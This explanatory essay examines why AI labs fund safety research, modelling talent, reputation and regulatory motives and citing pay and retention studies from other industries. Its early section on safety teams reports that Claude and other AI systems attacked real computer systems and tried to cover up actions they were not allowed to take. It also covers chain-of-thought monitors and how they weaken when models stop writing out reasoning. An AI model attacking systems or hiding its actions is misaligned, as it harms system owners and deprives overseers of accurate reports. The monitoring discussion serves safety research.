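# Talent, reputation and regulation as reasons AI labs fund safety research, and what automation does to them

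## Why a company would pay for safety research it cannot sell

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Most of their researchers do capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. A smaller number do safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect or limit the harm they could do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them.

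Customers pay for access to models, not for a paper on how a model might deceive its makers, and a lab that publishes such a paper gives it to its rivals for free. Labs still write these papers, and the usual explanations are that safety research helps them hire and keep good people, earn public trust, and improve their standing with governments. These explanations developed when skilled humans did nearly all AI research, and AI systems now do a growing part of it.

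### What a safety team does

Google DeepMind's main group working on catastrophic risks from AI is its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment Team. Much of the team's recent work concerns the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. A second model can read this text and flag signs of planned misconduct. Many researchers doubted the value of this monitoring because the written reasoning often fails to match how the model reached its answer. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) present their team's view that the mismatch occurs mostly on easy tasks, which the model could have done without writing out its reasoning. When a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, they argue, the text must contain the information a monitor needs. The team tested this argument experimentally, then worked with Google's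 security staff to build monitors into the AI agents that Google uses internally.

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what goes on inside a model. It used to aim to break a neural network down into understandable parts and explain how they fit together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that Anthropic's model, Claude, and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and someone has to find out what the model was "thinking" when it did so. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which weakens the kind of monitor that Google DeepMind has been building.

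OpenAI lists similar duties in a job advertisement for a team working on agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Staff turn real failures into training material that should prevent further failures, build measurements that show whether a fix worked, and design oversight that stops harmful actions without making the agent useless.

This is more practical work than safety teams used to do. Shah and Farquhar write that their group once avoided the everyday problems of Gemini, Google's main model family, and now looks for projects that can go into the product. They expect the AI systems that will soon speed up AI research to resemble today's models, so progress on today's models should carry over. A monitor that runs inside Gemini is also worth something to Google, whereas a theory of how to control superhuman AI probably isn't yet.

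### Who gets the benefit

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Published safety research nearly meets both conditions. Suppose a lab could spend $10 million to develop a method for detecting deceptive models, and the method would prevent $50 million in harm. The lab would gain only $4 million, because most of the harm would have fallen on others and rivals would copy the method from the paper. The project would therefore lose the lab $6 million, even though its total benefits exceed its cost by $40 million. A lab that considers only its own finances will turn the project down, and so will its competitors, since each would rather someone else paid for it.

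Rivals use each other's work. Anthropic's researchers developed the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced an improved version, released the code, and linked to a public demonstration that runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google DeepMind's auditing tool Gram, which tests whether a model is inclined to sabotage its users' work, builds on Petri, a tool that Anthropic had given away. Google DeepMind in turn released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for one of its open models, so that outsiders could use them for research.

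The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies across the industry may have too little reason to invest in research that would reduce harms when those harms fall on third parties and are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that research requires large spending before anyone knows whether it will pay off, and calls joint safety research "essentially a public good". Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a formal model of the supply chain to show that the company supplying the AI model may underinvest. The case is theoretical so far. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says only that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply, and Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, leave open how much the public-good framework helps with advanced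 AI.

A lab can keep its safety results to itself, which is one reason for caution. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post based partly on conversations with current and former lab employees, collects evidence that frontier labs leave some safety work unpublished. A former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the safety work there was never published. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had embargoed "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months. A senior Anthropic employee described a policy of publishing safety research even where it hurt the company commercially, though not all of it was published.

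The post suggests several self-interested reasons for secrecy. A lab might want to be the only one with a reputation for safe models, get a head start on complying with stricter laws, or keep a technique that also makes its product more useful. The post states with confidence that labs withhold some research, but it is much more tentative about why, and suggests that dull reasons such as lack of time probably account for most of it. Even so, because a lab can keep research secret, the $4 million in the example is not fixed. A lab can raise its share by publishing less, but it then gives up whatever it would have gained from outsiders seeing the work, which may be worth more.

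### What the company gets back

The private return on safety research is the benefit to the company that pays for it, as distinct from the benefit to everyone. Some of that return comes from a better product. A model that follows instructions and doesn't invent things sells better, even to buyers who don't worry about AI risk. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers intended it as a safety technique, and it made chatbots useful enough to support an industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also makes a commercial case for interpretability. He argues that businesses keep AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on what the models will do, and a few mistakes could do serious harm.

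Outsiders can't see the budgets, so an informed guess may be the best available estimate of how much safety research this direct commercial return pays for. In the comments under *a rocket interpretability analogy*, a LessWrong forum post about why interpretability attracts so much support, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the directly commercial case accounts for less than half of the funding for lab staff whose stated aim is to prevent an AI takeover. Greenblatt cited personal experience and a sense of what those teams work on, and declined to argue the point further. If the estimate is roughly right, labs provide more than half of that money for other reasons.

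Ben Pace suggested two reasons why labs invest in safety. The charitable one was that they invest in it as they would in any problem they expect to meet later. The "more cynical hypothesis" was that safety investment is "a worthwhile political ploy to attract talent and look responsible to regulators and intelligentsia". Pace made this early statement of the idea in passing and without data, but it covers the main returns a lab might get without selling anything.

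The talent motive is funding safety research because it helps recruit and keep staff. Safety-minded staff are employees in any role, including capabilities research, whose choice of employer depends partly on its safety record. An engineer who makes training runs cheaper is valuable to every lab, and if that engineer would rather work somewhere with a serious safety team, attracting them offsets part of the team's cost. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future AI systems, resigned, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, read the move as a sign that a lab's safety record might start to matter in the competition for staff, where pay packages reportedly ran as high as $10 million. Leike worked on safety,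 so his move is weak evidence about engineers in general. But with pay that high, a safety team wouldn't have to sway many people to cover a good part of its cost.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion offered a less flattering version of the talent motive, arguing that interpretability gives young researchers the skills of an ordinary machine-learning engineer, and that labs like to sponsor it because some of those recruits will later move into capabilities work. Greenblatt doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind hired on that basis, but found it plausible for junior positions on Anthropic's interpretability team. On this account, a lab would value its safety team more for training staff than for its research.

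Reputation is a motive for funding safety research because the research earns a lab the trust of customers, partners and the public. This motive and the direct commercial return can both lead to sales, but reputation matters for qualities the buyer can't check. A customer trying out a model can find out in an afternoon whether it follows instructions, but not whether it will leak confidential files once in ten million uses. For that, the customer has to rely on what it believes about the people who built the model. Safety research can change that belief even if it is never used in the product.

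Labs also fund safety research because it improves how governments treat them. Officials may impose lighter rules on a lab they regard as responsible, or listen to it more closely when they draft new ones. A lab with a working safety team can also comply with new rules sooner than its competitors.

These three are non-market returns because the lab gets them through the goodwill of employees, the public and officials, not through a better product. In the example above, they would have to be worth at least $6 million together for the project to make sense on purely selfish grounds. They are hard to tell apart in practice because one well-received paper can impress a job applicant, a bank and a senator, and the lab itself may not know which of them it wanted to impress.

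### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Research automation means AI systems taking over the tasks of AI researchers, from writing code to choosing experiments. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, found that frontier labs were already using their own models to build better ones, with the clearest gains in coding and other engineering. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Automation of work that calls for judgment had progressed more slowly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues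 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had models design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This gap matters for safety research in particular because designing tests is a large part of it.

### Scarce people and expensive research

Automation could weaken the non-market returns in two separate ways, and it helps to consider which of the two applies to each return.

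Human researchers may become less scarce relative to the work that needs doing. That would weaken the talent motive, because a lab will pay to keep safety-minded staff content only while losing them would hurt it. If a lab can replace a departing engineer with more computing time, it has less reason to care what that engineer thinks of its safety record. The opposite could happen for a while if the few people who direct large numbers of AI researchers become harder to replace than anyone was before.

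Safety research may also become cheap to produce. That matters to the reputation and regulatory motives to the extent that outsiders treat safety spending as a costly signal, meaning an action that shows a hidden quality because those who lack it would find the action too expensive. A lab gives up much less by having its models write fifty safety papers over a weekend than by assigning fifty scarce researchers to safety, and a careless lab could generate the papers too. But customers and regulators who check whether the models actually behave better have no reason to mind how little the research cost.

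Lower costs can also work in favour of safety spending. If automation cut the cost of the $10 million project to $3 million, the lab's own $4 million gain would cover it without any benefit to recruitment, reputation or regulation. The amount of safety research could therefore grow even if the non-market returns shrank. How far costs would fall is uncertain, because experiments need computing power as well as labour, and a chip running a safety experiment can't serve a customer at the same time.

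None of this assumes that the people who run AI companies are insincere. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a study of when competing firms would slow down without government pressure, notes that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that getting safety right matters more than any company's momentum, and that OpenAI has moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. Such statements also help a company's reputation, so they can't establish its motives, and actions are somewhat better evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes doing admirable things that substantially hurt its own interests, but finds its conduct at other times deeply disappointing.

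A chief executive can fear what AI might do and also notice that safety work attracts good applicants. Both reasons favour the same budget, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it is due to each, and the executive may not know either. The two reasons favour different budgets only when the company's own return from the research falls. It then matters how much of the spending a lab would keep up once the research no longer helped with hiring, public trust or governments.

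## Economic models of the three motives

### What customers pay for

In the $10 million project, the lab received little of the benefit because most of the harm would have fallen on outsiders. A lab can also miss out on the benefit when it goes to its own customers. Tsoy models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier loses no reputation and owes no compensation, so its only reason to make the model safer is that the agencies will pay more for a safer one.

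The supplier moves first and chooses how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. Tsoy writes an agency's cost per unit of sales as

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the supplier trains on, and k is the amount the agency adds. With perfect training, the cost would fall to a. The parameter b sets how expensive the remaining errors are, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the supplier's general data carries over to the agency's particular task.

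The supplier pays for the training before it negotiates, so if it and the agencies bargain equally well, it bears the whole cost and gets half the gain. Under subscription fees, with ρ at one half, Tsoy's formulas then imply that the supplier uses about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the combined profit of everyone in the chain.

This needn't make the chatbots less safe. As long as the agencies do some safety training themselves, they make up the whole shortfall, and the waste is that ten agencies each pay for work the supplier could have done once. If the agencies do none, the chatbots are only as safe as the supplier makes them. Even then the supplier may do enough, because each agency will pay for a safer chatbot to take customers from the others.

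The agencies would gain as a group by paying the supplier to invest more in safety. But each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for a benefit that its competitors will share. Tsoy argues that having several suppliers would lower the fees without changing how much the suppliers invest in safety, provided that switching between them is costly.

Tsoy's supplier also has no employees who might resign over its conduct, so the model leaves out all three non-market returns.

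### The value of keeping staff happy

A safety programme can save a lab money on its other staff. Some people will accept lower pay to work for an employer whose conduct they approve of, and the share of pay they give up is the pay discount. They may also be less likely to leave. A simple formula for the yearly saving is

yearly return = N × w × d + N × q × c

N is the number of safety-minded staff, w is what each could earn at a rival lab, and d is the pay discount. The programme lowers each person's chance of quitting in a given year by q. Each departure costs the lab c, which includes recruitment, months of lost work, and the value of the person's knowledge to a competitor.

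Suppose a lab has 500 safety-minded staff who could each earn $1 million a year elsewhere. These figures and those below are illustrative, not estimates. If staff accept 10% less pay because the lab has a safety research programme, the lab saves $50 million a year. If the programme also cuts the yearly chance of quitting by 5 percentage points, 25 fewer people leave each year, which saves another $50 million at $2 million per replacement. The combined $100 million would pay for 50 safety researchers at $2 million each, including their computing.

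Most of the 500 need not work on safety, so the talent motive could support a safety budget much larger than the cost of replacing the safety team.

However, the formula can easily exaggerate the savings by counting the same goodwill twice, once as lower pay and once as less quitting. Suppose an engineer who could earn $1 million at a rival would give up exactly $100,000 a year for the programme. If the lab pays $100,000 less, the engineer is no better off than at the rival and no less likely to leave. If the lab pays the full $1 million, the engineer has a good reason to stay, but the lab saves nothing on pay. The baseline example can count both savings only if the programme is worth more than $100,000 a year to the typical member of the group. Anyone applying the formula to real data therefore has to measure the fall in quitting at the reduced salary.

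The $100 million is also the value of having any programme at all, so it is little help in deciding how large the programme should be. If a $20 million programme would satisfy nearly all of the 500, spending another $80 million would save almost nothing on pay or replacements. A lab with only the talent motive would keep spending until another dollar on safety saved less than a dollar on staff. Where it stopped would depend on whether employees could tell a thorough programme from a small, well-publicised one.

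### When every lab has a safety team

The pay discount depends on what other labs offer. In a simple example, two labs compete for an engineer who is worth $1 million a year to either of them and would give up $100,000 to work somewhere with a serious safety programme. If only Lab A has such a programme, it can hire the engineer for slightly more than $900,000. If Lab B then starts an equally good one, the two labs bid against each other until the salary reaches $1 million.

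The engineer now gets both the full salary and the safety programme, so d has fallen to zero. The retention advantage disappears too, because someone unhappy at A can find an equally good programme at B. Both labs pay for a programme, but their staff are no cheaper or more loyal than if neither lab had a safety team. The $100 million has disappeared across the industry.

Neither lab can safely end its safety programme alone, though. If only A did so, it would have to pay the engineer $1.1 million to match B's offer. With 500 such employees, A would face $50 million a year in extra pay or many resignations. The talent motive can therefore sustain safety spending that gives no lab an advantage, much as companies keep offering health insurance after all their competitors have started to offer it. The labs would save money if they all cut back at once, and the talent motive would not prevent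 that.

Labs may keep some of the pay discount if they compete for staff mainly with employers outside the industry. An engineer choosing between a lab and a trading firm might accept lower pay from any lab with a safety team. But labs that bid hard against each other for the same engineer will still lose most of that saving to higher pay.

### Does a larger supply of applicants weaken them?

A LessWrong post, *it will cost you nothing to bribe a utilitarian*, presents a model in which safety-minded applicants get almost nothing for joining a lab. Its author calls it a joke article but means the point seriously. In the model, a lab wants to hire a minimum number of people known to care about safety, because their presence gives it credibility with the public and governments. In return it offers a concession, which the author calls a "safety premium".

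Suppose hiring 50 such people is worth $100 million to the lab. If they bargained as a group, they could demand up to $2 million each in extra safety spending. The lab instead offers each of them $1,000 in extra safety spending. A utilitarian judges an action by its consequences, and refusing would mean the lab spends nothing extra, so everyone accepts. The lab gets $100 million of credibility for $50,000.

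A commenter objected that this works only with a single lab, because several labs would have to bid against each other for the same people. The author replied that a stream of people willing to work for the labs will drive the premium down, however many labs there are.

An example shows when each of them is right. Suppose two labs have 50 posts each, and each hire is worth $2 million to either lab. If there are 80 suitable applicants, 20 posts will stay empty. A lab with an empty post will outbid any offer below $2 million, so the applicants get nearly the full value of joining. If there are 120 applicants, 20 will be left without a post, and any of them would replace someone who asked for a premium. The premium then falls close to zero, even though the labs compete.

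The commenter's argument therefore applies to people who are scarce, and the author's to everyone else. Experienced engineers are probably closer to the first group, since every lab wants them for reasons unrelated to safety. A newcomer whose main qualification is concern about AI risk is in a much weaker position.

Neither of them considered that a larger supply of safety-minded people can also make a safety programme more worthwhile. A lab has to give each employee a separate pay rise, whereas one programme can satisfy all of them. If the number of safety-minded staff rose from 500 to 1,000, with the other figures unchanged, the yearly return would double to $200 million. Each person would have less bargaining power, because losing any one of them would hurt the lab less. Together they would still give the lab a stronger reason to invest, provided they took jobs that would otherwise have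 gone to people who didn't care about safety.

The applicants in the post also reason in unusual isolation. If they knew the others faced the same offer, they could refuse together and ask for more. The author suggests that criticism from friends and colleagues might have a similar effect by making it less attractive to join on poor terms.

### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a company will keep a promise about quality that buyers can't check in advance and no court can enforce. In their model, all companies have the same technology, and their managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. A company can cheat by selling a cheap version at the full price, but after the sale every buyer learns the true quality and never comes back.

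Let π be the yearly profit from honest business, g the profit in the one year of cheating, and r the yearly interest rate. Honest profits continuing forever are worth π / r today, and a single year's cheating is worth g / (1 + r). The company keeps its promise only if

π / r > g / (1 + r)

If a lab makes $200 million a year from customers who trust it, that trust is worth $2 billion at an interest rate of 10%. The lab could skip several months of safety testing, release its next model before its competitors, and make $1 billion this year, which is worth about $909 million today. If skipping the tests would destroy that trust, the lab does better to finish them. The temptation is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists delaying a release for more testing among the choices that risk losing customers to less cautious competitors.

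Under this condition, a company has nothing to lose by cheating if competition drives the price down to the cost of making a good product, because honest business then earns it nothing beyond its costs. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers must pay more than the cost of quality to get it, and they compare the extra payment to "protection money". A price war among labs could therefore weaken the reputation motive even if customers cared about safety as much as before. Expected growth has the opposite effect, because a lab with small profits today may guard its reputation carefully if it expects large ones later.

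The example also assumes that customers are certain to find out. Suppose they have only a chance s of discovering the cheating each year. A short extension of the model shows that the lab stays honest only while

g / π < 1 + s / r

If discovery is certain and the interest rate is 10%, cheating is more profitable than honesty only when it brings in more than 11 times the honest profit, which is $2.2 billion for this lab. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the threshold falls to three times the honest profit, or $600 million, and the lab takes the $1 billion. The chance of discovery could be even lower for safety failures that are very rare or that nobody can trace to the model.

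Safety research enters the model as a kind of deposit. When honest companies earn more than their costs, others want to join the market. Cutting prices would make buyers suspicious, so companies compete by spending the extra profit on things that lose their value if customers leave. Klein and Leffler's examples include an expensive sign with the company's name on it and a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. Advertising serves the same purpose, because a company that has spent heavily on its name has shown buyers how much it could lose. In the signalling model associated with the economist Michael Spence, spending reveals which companies were better to begin with, whereas Klein and Leffler's companies differ only in what they have at stake.

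By this standard, a safety team is an imperfect deposit, because only costs that a company can't recover count towards it. The money spent on last year's papers is gone, and a scandal would destroy the trust those papers earned. But the lab could immediately move the researchers and computers to capabilities research. A $100 million safety budget might therefore give a lab less reason to keep its promises than $100 million of advertising. However, the safety budget can also make the product safer, and Klein and Leffler expect competition to favour deposits that are useful to buyers in their own right.

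For reputation to motivate care, it also has to attach to individual companies. If buyers can't tell which company made a faulty product, they lose trust in all of them, and each company bears only part of the loss from its own cheating. A serious accident that the public blamed on "AI" would hurt careful labs too, so each lab gains less from being careful.

### Acting before the government does

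Companies sometimes adopt stricter standards than the law requires in order to avoid a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) models this for polluting factories. The companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to organise and campaign for a law. If it does, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the outcome determines how much more pollution the companies must cut.

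Companies can head off a law by voluntarily giving the public less than the law would, because campaigning for a law is expensive. Suppose a campaign would cost the public $30 million and win a law worth $100 million to it, a net gain of $70 million. If the companies voluntarily do something worth slightly more than $70 million to the public, it has no reason to campaign. The companies avoid their own lobbying costs and can choose the cheapest way to make the improvement.

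In the full model, voluntary measures also change the law that a campaign would produce. Companies that have already cut pollution fight harder against further cuts, and the public has less to demand. Under the conditions Maxwell and colleagues concentrate on, a later law would still increase the total cut in pollution, so the public can accept the voluntary measures and keep the option of asking for more. This is why they find that successful voluntary action leaves both sides better off than the political fight would have. The result may still fall short of what would be best for society, because lobbying already produces a law that is too weak and the voluntary standard can be even further from the ideal.

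How much the companies do voluntarily depends on the public's cost of organising. When that cost is very high, the public can't threaten them with a law, and the companies do nothing. As it falls, they have to offer more to keep the public from campaigning. If it falls far enough, preventing a campaign may cost more than fighting it, and the companies may abandon voluntary action and spend the money on lobbying instead. For AI labs, growing public concern should therefore increase voluntary safety work up to a point, but beyond that could reduce it.

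When several companies face a possible law, they also have to share the effort of preventing it. Each would prefer that the others bear the expense, so the level of voluntary action that a united industry would choose isn't stable. A company acting alone contributes only when its share determines whether the public campaigns for the law. Voluntary action can still succeed, but in fewer cases than if the companies could agree on a common standard. Having more companies makes agreement harder but can also change how strong a law they face, so the overall effect is unclear.

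Maxwell and colleagues tested the main prediction on 17 toxic chemicals whose release the United States government did not regulate. Total emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Emissions per dollar of industrial output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation. They adjusted for the possibility that pollution affects membership, but membership could still reflect other pressures, such as local customers who avoid polluters. A new federal programme had also begun to publish each factory's emissions during the same period. The results fit the theory but can't show how much of the fall came from fear of new laws.

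A company may also act early because it wants a stricter law. Lyon contrasts two cases in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003). After the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, American chemical companies created a joint programme called Responsible Care, partly to discourage heavy government intervention. DuPont, the leading producer of the ozone-damaging refrigerants called CFCs, acted alone when it volunteered in 1988 to stop making them by 1999. Two years later governments agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes and gained more from the decision than any other company.

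DuPont's promise showed governments that a ban was affordable. A lab with an unusually good safety team could similarly show that a demanding standard is achievable by meeting it, then ask for a law that its competitors would struggle to follow. The same safety budget could therefore support lobbying against regulation if the lab wanted to protect the industry, or for regulation if it wanted to protect its own lead.

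Showing that safety is affordable also carries a risk. Maxwell points out in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a company with low compliance costs may become a target for strict enforcement once a law passes, so it might prefer to do as little as everyone else and keep its chance of lenient treatment. A lab that has found a cheap way to make its models safer could have the same reason to keep quiet about it.

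In some economic models, companies want regulation because it solves a problem they can't solve themselves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Both would profit if both invested more in safety, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Minimum standards can raise both companies' profits and make the product safer. But a standard set below the level of safety the market would have produced anyway can do the opposite, because the builder of the general model may cut its own investment until the product only just meets the standard.

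Tsoy finds no such reversal in a model with competition and bargaining over fees. In that model, minimum standards never reduce investment in safety, although very strict ones can drive the supplier out of the market. The two results differ on the side effects of a weak rule because the models describe the market differently. Neither study includes data on AI companies that could settle the disagreement.

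### What has to be true for the models to hold

Employees, customers and officials can reward or punish only the conduct they notice, and they see different things. Employees can see whether a safety team gets computing time and whether managers listen to it. Customers mostly see failures that become public, and officials see what a lab shows them or has to report. The talent motive may therefore lead labs to fund safety work that outsiders never hear about, as long as staff care about the work itself and not only about the lab's image. The reputation and regulatory motives lead labs to favour work that is easy to display.

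Adding up the returns also requires them to be separate. In the LessWrong model, a lab hires safety-minded people because they improve its standing with the public and governments. If a lab counts hiring a well-known researcher as a gain in talent and the resulting goodwill as a gain in reputation, it may be counting one benefit twice.

Tsoy considers only ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more safety data, and leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency can pay an AI supplier for fewer mistakes about cancelled bookings, but it won't pay much to reduce a small chance of disaster for everyone. The direct commercial return is therefore probably weakest for research on the risks that worry safety advocates most.

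Maxwell and colleagues assume that companies can't take back their voluntary measures. That is reasonable for cleaner machinery built into a factory, but a lab can shrink its safety team in the next budget. A public that expected this would have good reason to campaign for a law anyway. A voluntary standard is more convincing if breaking it would be expensive, for example because the lab has written it into customer contracts.

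The reputation model depends on a company expecting to keep making sales. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a company will make its last sale, no extra payment can keep it honest. It will cheat in the final year because it has no later customers to lose. Buyers foresee this and pay only for low quality that year, which leaves the company with nothing to protect in the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Uncertainty about the date can prevent this. But a lab whose leaders expected one model to give them a permanent lead over every competitor might treat its release as something close to a last sale, and would then have little commercial reason to protect its reputation.

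## Experiments and pay studies from other industries

Talent gives a lab a strong reason to fund safety research only if staff accept less pay, or stay longer, because of how their employer behaves. Economists have measured both effects outside AI. Most estimates of the pay discount in ordinary long-term jobs are between 4% and 20%. Higher estimates come from short online jobs.

### Biologists with several job offers

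Comparing the pay of scientists at different companies can mislead, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom to publish. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, avoids this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first research post after a doctorate and looking for a long-term job. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 people, each of whom had more than one, according to *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes.

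Across all the offers, employers that encouraged published science seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could easily have been chance. When Stern compared offers made to the same biologist, those employers paid less. Williams reads the main estimate as a discount of about 20% (an exact conversion from logarithms gives 17%). The results were similar without university jobs, so low academic pay doesn't explain the discount.

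Stern's model suggests that scientists may value publishing even more than this. It gives the wage as

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α) × SCI

Here γ is the scientist's ability, and β₀ is what each unit of ability is worth to any employer. SCI is 1 if the employer encourages science and 0 if it doesn't. The value the scientist places on doing science is α, the gain in productivity from doing it is β, and φ is the share of that gain the scientist can get through bargaining. Suppose contact with outside science makes a researcher worth $60,000 a year more to the company, and the researcher gets a third of that, or $20,000. If the researcher would give up $40,000 to be allowed to publish, pay falls by only $20,000.

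Apart from the small sample, the main weakness is that Stern can't rule out career motives. A biologist may accept lower pay now because published papers will bring better offers later. A lab that hired safety researchers on those terms would save on their pay but couldn't count on them to stay. Stern also measured how much pay people would give up to publish their own work, which is weak evidence about engineers who will never write a safety paper.

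### What applicants give up for a good employer

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) comes closer to the engineer's situation, because the work was ordinary and only the information about the employer varied. In the first of two experiments, Burbano offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, up to 30 cents for a minute of interpreting images. Workers said which payments they would accept, and then a payment was drawn at random. Those who had rejected that amount didn't get the job, so workers had no reason to overstate the pay they required.

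Most of the workers had first read that the company gave money to charity. In a final sample of 434, they would accept 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for those who hadn't read this message. The 11% discount was only marginally significant. Workers with perfect ratings from earlier employers responded far more strongly. Those who hadn't read the message wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, and nearly all of that premium disappeared among those who had.

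For the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on the freelance site Elance. Applicants who read that the company aimed to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among the others. But only 79 people bid, and a few very high bids account for much of the gap. It shrank to about $30 when Burbano removed the extremes and adjusted for the bidders' experience and sex. The message also promised customers excellent service, which may have affected the bids.

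Burbano asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they had interpreted the charity programme. Those who took it as a sign that the employer would treat them well had asked for less money, but those who said it made them feel good had not, once Burbano controlled for their other beliefs. These are only correlations, but they suggest that workers had a self-interested reason to ask for less, since online workers have to guess whether an employer they don't know will pay them. An AI researcher can ask friends at the lab what it is like to work there, and so may need such a signal less.

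A good reputation might also bring in more applicants. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry company and advertised in 12 American cities. About 1,100 people asked for details. Each reply offered $11 or $15 an hour, chosen at random, and half the replies included four sentences about serving charities at cost.

| Hourly pay | Applied without the social message | Applied with it |
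|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30% | 38% |
| $15 | 41% | 49% |

The four-sentence message raised applications by about 24% and the extra $4 raised them by about 32%, so the message had about three quarters of the effect of a large pay rise. Given the sample sizes, the margin of error is fairly wide, and the true effect of the message is probably between 3 and 14 percentage points.

Hedblom and colleagues then hired 170 of the applicants for up to ten days. They estimated that people recruited with the social message spent 15% less time on each task and made slightly fewer mistakes. On these figures, a social programme costing $1 million a year would pay for itself at a company with at least 411 data-entry workers. The calculation assumes that the benefits last, though the recruits worked only about five days on average, for two hours a day.

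### Lower pay in greener industries

Short experiments can't show whether a pay discount lasts through years in the job and competition between employers. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, used official records of the Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They had 300 people rate 95 industries for environmental sustainability, then compared pay in the top fifth with pay in the rest. The main analysis covers men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests had measured their reasoning and personal skills.

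Men in the greenest industries earned about 8% less than men elsewhere with the same occupation and similar schooling, test scores and location. Among IT specialists, the gap was 9.8%. The gap was about 5% for people who had worked in both kinds of industry and nearly 10% for those who had worked in only one. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the people who care most about the environment choose a green industry and stay there. The gap was still substantial after more than ten years with the same employer.

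Frontier labs compete for staff within one industry, so a comparison between companies in the same industry is a better guide to them. The discount was smaller in that comparison, with companies that had the best environmental rating in their industry paying about 4% less than their peers. Pay was also higher in years when bad news damaged a company's reputation, as expected if staff wanted compensation for working there.

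The weakness is that people chose where to work, and green industries may be attractive in other ways. Krueger and colleagues checked for shorter hours, better career prospects and safer jobs, and none explained the gap. However, they found no relation between pay and how socially responsible people thought an industry was, a measure that is arguably closer to AI safety than recycling or clean water is. They point out that high pay may make an industry look responsible, which could hide a pay discount. They also cite newer surveys and experiments from Brazil and Switzerland in which workers were willing to give up pay for more sustainable or meaningful jobs.

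### Whether staff stay longer

The other saving in the talent formula comes from keeping staff who would otherwise have quit. *Corporate social initiatives and employee retention* (Bode, Singh and Rogan, 2015) studied about 10,000 employees of a global management consultancy. The firm let consultants work on projects for charities and development organisations if they took a pay cut. Snoeren's *Allow Your Employees to Save the World* puts their pay during the projects at half their normal salary, and there was still a long waiting list.

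*Corporate Social Initiatives Facilitate Employee Retention* (2016), the three researchers' summary of the research, reports that participants were up to 32% less likely to leave than comparable colleagues. If 15% of consultants normally left each year, a 32% reduction would lower that to about 10%, a drop close to the 5 points assumed in the earlier example of a lab with 500 safety-minded staff.

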